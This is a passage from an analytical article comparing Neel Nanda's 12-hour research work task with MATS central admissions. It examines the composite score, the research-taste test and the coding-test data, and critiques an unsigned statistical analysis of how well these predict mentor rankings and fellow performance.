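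Nanda replies that he designed the exercise to be useful whatever the outcome. He calls it a fairly realistic simulation of research and says candidates often learn a lot and are surprised by how much they get done. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career.

This is plausible for someone who wants to find out whether they like interpretability, since 12 hours is a short test compared with Bailey's six months of funding. It is less convincing for an experienced researcher who already knows, or for someone applying for the third time. Nanda is also passing on what people chose to tell him, and those who felt they had wasted a week have less reason to write. His figure for how much participants value the exploration phase doesn't help, because it comes only from people he admitted.

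Feedback would make the task more useful to rejected applicants, because a researcher working alone may not notice a circular method or a missing baseline. Without it, they can't easily tell whether the problem was the idea, the checks or the writing, and may repeat the same mistake in the next round. Rosser, Bailey and the applicant who did the multiplication project don't mention getting any feedback on their applications.

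## How other MATS mentors and central admissions choose

Nanda asks everyone who applies to his stream for a long piece of work at the start. Most MATS applicants begin with a few hours of forms and short essays, and only those who pass each stage do more.

### The central route

For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS ran admissions in three stages. Applicants first chose one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as policy or biosecurity, each with its own streams. They described their background, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words, named two referees and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.

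Applicants to the empirical track, which covers research that relies on machine-learning experiments, next took one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill. They had three to five hours for the coding test. Those who passed chose streams and answered each stream's questions. In the last stage, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS then used both the mentors' and the applicants' rankings to decide on offers. It contacts referees only for applicants who get far enough, and sends the referees a form instead of asking for a letter.

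MATS says in its general advice that it selects about 4–7% of applicants, and that the strongest have a clear commitment to its mission, a relevant track record and credible references. It gives education and seniority less weight in the empirical track than in other tracks. For the empirical track, MATS wants people who can run experiments, iterate quickly and tell which experiments are worth running, which is close to what Nanda wants.

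MATS's rule on language models is almost the opposite of Nanda's. MATS bars applicants from using them to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, and may disqualify people who do. Each rule suits the evidence being judged, because reviewers learn little about an applicant from a 300-word essay that a model wrote, whereas Nanda also has experiments to look at. MATS itself used a language model to screen and grade applications in the Summer 2026 round.

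One successful applicant for autumn 2026 spent 35 to 40 hours on the process. The first form took about two hours and the tests about four. Writing 14 answers for nine streams took 20 to 25 hours, and preparing for one 25-minute interview took another ten. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, and OpenAI's safety team made an offer. The applicant had done research in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine-learning experience to list. The applicant thinks a similar person could finish in about 24 hours by choosing fewer streams.

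That is close to the 22 hours Nanda allows, though someone who fails at the first central stage has lost only about two.

The applicant believes their essay got them the interview, and advises others to propose research that isn't obvious. Suggesting a follow-up already proposed in a paper shows no original thought. The applicant also recommends including details such as which models to run and how each intermediate result would change the plan. Such an essay shows a mentor some of an applicant's research taste, but not what they do when the first experiment fails.

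Mentors vary in how much they care about essays. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024) concludes that written answers mattered less than expected and that research experience close to the mentor's own interests mattered more. One offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer. Most of the interviews were about research ideas, with follow-up questions to make them concrete.

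### What individual mentors want

Arthur Conmy, formerly at Google DeepMind and now at Anthropic, puts speed first, calling fast execution "highly important" on his MATS page. He also values a good sense of what to do next, but he likes to be closely involved in projects and finds it easier to steer scholars than to teach them to work fast. Nanda doesn't worry much about applicants' research taste for a similar reason.

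When Conmy interviews people from Nanda's sprint, there is already good evidence of how fast they work, and he can ask about their decisions.

Abram Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means to be an agent, and particularly on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Applicants must be able to read and write proofs and know some probability and expected utility theory. According to his MATS page, *Abram Demski*, an applicant's fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Multiplying the two favours balanced applicants, since someone with 5 out of 10 for each skill would get 25 and someone with 9 and 1 would get only 9. Demski says, though, that a person who excels at one and has almost none of the other could still be an acceptable fit. He would learn little about either skill from twelve hours of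 experiments on a language model.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, who supervises safety research at Anthropic, weighted what makes collaborators succeed in his projects: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly, 20% for setting the project's direction, 5% for clear communication and 5% for everything else. Implementation speed alone made up 45 of the 70 points. He was not describing how he admits collaborators, and he excluded interpretability. He gives execution more weight with beginners, because he often sets the direction himself.

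Even within interpretability, mentors have asked for different things. On *AI Interpretability*, a MATS page from 2024, Lee Sharkey asked for a written project proposal and listed scientific background, mathematics, engineering, interest in safety and conscientiousness among his criteria. He guessed that inventing a project would neither help nor hurt an applicant on average. He was most excited by people who could find good research directions themselves, but expected most applicants to be worse than he was at finding ones that interested him. On the same page, Nanda said he had accepted scholars with weak mathematics and preferred a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating but overconfident one.

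### An unsigned analysis of the admissions data

Most of the public evidence on how well these methods work comes from *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned, and no outside page appears to name its author. The author probably worked at or for MATS, because they had applicants' test scores and mentors' private ratings of fellows, and titled one part *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* MATS has not confirmed this.

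The technical notes mention CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, so an AI system probably did some of the work. The text also contradicts its tables in several places, and the tables are more reliable there. For example, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* concludes that streams working on AI control and oversight count mathematics strongly against applicants, but its table shows a slight preference for it.

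### The composite score

In the Summer 2026 round, the first with fully central review, MATS used a composite score to decide which empirical applicants mentors would see. A language model graded each applicant's materials against a rubric. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counted for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%.

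MATS also reduced the research mark if the applicant's experience was far from their chosen streams. Applicants with directly relevant experience kept the full mark, those with adjacent experience kept 85% of it, and those with distant experience kept 60%. Suppose each part is marked out of 4, like the composite. An applicant with 4 for research and 3 for the rest would get a composite of 3.5 with directly relevant experience and 2.7 with distant experience. Nanda's task has no such discount, which helps people new to interpretability.

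The weights were a matter of judgement. As a check, *Are the composite weights right?* fitted new weights to the streams' choices. The weight on research skills rose to 57%, mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. But the new weights matched the streams' choices only slightly better, and equal weights for all five parts worked as well as the original formula.

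*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tested how well the composite predicts whether at least one stream ranks an applicant. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked empirical applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher composite 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is partly because MATS used the composite to screen out low scorers before mentors ranked applicants. Among the 791 applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%.

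Streams also select for different strengths, so a single score has to be a compromise. The eight interpretability streams in the analysis, which don't include Nanda's, strongly favoured mathematics and relevant research skills. The control and oversight streams leaned towards software engineering and soft skills.

The samples for individual mentors are too small to conclude much from. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking of people with the order of their composite scores. Conmy's ranking tended to reverse the composite order, with a correlation of −0.60, and Demski's barely followed it, at 0.15. But Conmy ranked only eight people, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight.

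MATS also had a language model advise streams on each applicant. According to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it recommended 97.7% of the applications that streams went on to rank, but it also recommended 91% of all applications. Streams ranked 3% of the applications it recommended and 0.7% of the others.

### The research-taste test

Of the central admissions tools, the research-taste test comes closest to Nanda's aim. Applicants read a fictional research scenario, suggest hypotheses and decide which follow-ups matter most. The autumn 2026 applicant spent about an hour and a half on it and thought it was meant to test for sound reasoning without overconfidence. Applicants all get the same problem and run no experiments, so nobody gains from picking an easy problem or owning better hardware. But without experiments, the test can't show whether they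 would notice a bug or abandon a favourite idea when the data contradicted it.

Streams could choose whether to use the test in summer 2026, so only 393 of the 791 applicants took it. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* shows that streams ranked 47% of the people who exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who nearly met them and 12% of those who fell below them.

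The test predicted rankings about as well as the composite for the same people, at 63% against 62% on the measure above. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they seem to measure different things. But using both raised the figure only to 67%, according to *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, and that gain could be chance.

Streams seem to have known the test results when they ranked people. If so, the test would predict rankings partly because mentors trusted it. MATS flagged 24 test-takers for misusing AI tools. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as the group that exceeded expectations, so a language model can evidently do well on this test, but streams ranked only three of the 24.

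### Nanda's trainees and the composite

Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also appear in the central data for summer 2026, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. The composite passed nine of them and rejected 14. According to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, streams ranked eight of the 14 it rejected (57%) and five of the nine it passed (56%). The composite therefore didn't predict which of these trainees streams would rank, although groups this small could easily hide a real difference.

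Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants the composite rejected. The contrast with eight out of 14 is mostly due to the procedure. Nanda's trainees had another way to reach streams, but the 892 never got as far as applying to them, so almost none could have been ranked however good they were.

Some of the eight rankings may also be Nanda's own. The summary page, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, attributes most of them to his separate process, while the detailed page presents this as less certain. Nanda had planned to take about eight people that summer, and streams ranked 13 of the 23, so either he listed more people than he had places for or other mentors wanted some of them. If most of the rankings were his, they show that he liked people whose work he had just seen for five weeks. The two methods pick different people, but this evidence doesn't show which method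 picks better ones.

Nevertheless, according to the analysis, the composite "correctly identified" the 14 as below its bar. The 14 averaged 2.12, well above the printed cutoff of 0.00. That cutoff can't be right. The 14 lowest scorers who advanced in the normal way averaged 0.06, so some zeros may be missing scores. The rejected trainees' average was below the 2.46 for everyone who reached the mentors, but above the 1.78 for the other rejected applicants.

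### Predicting how fellows perform

Rankings show only whom mentors wanted, so how those people did afterwards is a better test. For three earlier cohorts (MATS 7.0 to 9.0), the analysis includes mentors' ratings of their fellows' domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. When an admitted applicant was paired at random with a rejected one, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70–78% of the time. Among admitted applicants, though, scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The analyst calls this finding robust and recommends that MATS drop the test or rely on it less.

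That goes further than the data support, because mentors rated only people who got in. If nearly all of them can code well, the remaining differences in coding may be too small to matter. Applicants can also make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another, so a useful test can look almost useless among those admitted.

Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 100 are strong coders and 100 have strong research judgement. The two strengths are unrelated, so ten people have both. Each strength adds one point to a fellow's performance. If everyone were admitted, strong coders would average 1.1 points and the rest 0.1, a gap of one point. If the programme instead admits only the 190 people with at least one strength, strong coders still average 1.1, but every weak coder admitted has strong judgement and scores 1. The gap among those admitted is only 0.1, even though strong coding still adds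 one point to performance.

Finding the same weak correlation in three cohorts doesn't remove this problem, since MATS selected people in all three. The coding test may be useless, or it may have already screened out the applicants who would have done poorly. To find out, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their scores.

Other information from applications did somewhat better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, but describes this as less than 25%, which is true only of the first. The same selection effect probably makes these figures too low, but the small samples push them up. The models for the second and third cohorts seem to have used about nine features on 67 and 55 people, and nine random numbers per person would appear to explain around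 15% of the variation in groups that size. The analysis mentions no correction for this.

The composite has had one outside check, against scores on a five-hour engineering task. The megastream, a group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations who share an application, gave the task to selected applicants. Among the 87 who completed it, the composite's correlation with their scores was 0.05 (plausible range −0.17 to 0.26). These applicants had already been through several rounds of selection, so the result is weak evidence. The megastream made offers to six of the 87. Other streams ranked about 23 of the 80 it turned down after the task, which shows how often mentors disagree about the same person.

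Mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from MATS 6.0 to 9.0, and did not visibly rise when MATS introduced partly central review in 9.0. But each mentor may rate fellows against others they have mentored, in which case the average would hardly change even if fellows improved.

None of these data show how well Nanda's task predicts research quality. The analyst called a comparison with Nanda's own rankings "out of scope", and the Summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet. Ratings from Nanda alone would not be enough, because he would be judging about eight people he had chosen himself. A proper test would compare his marks for the 12-hour task, including those for people he rejected, with later ratings of the applicants' research by someone who hadn't seen the marks.
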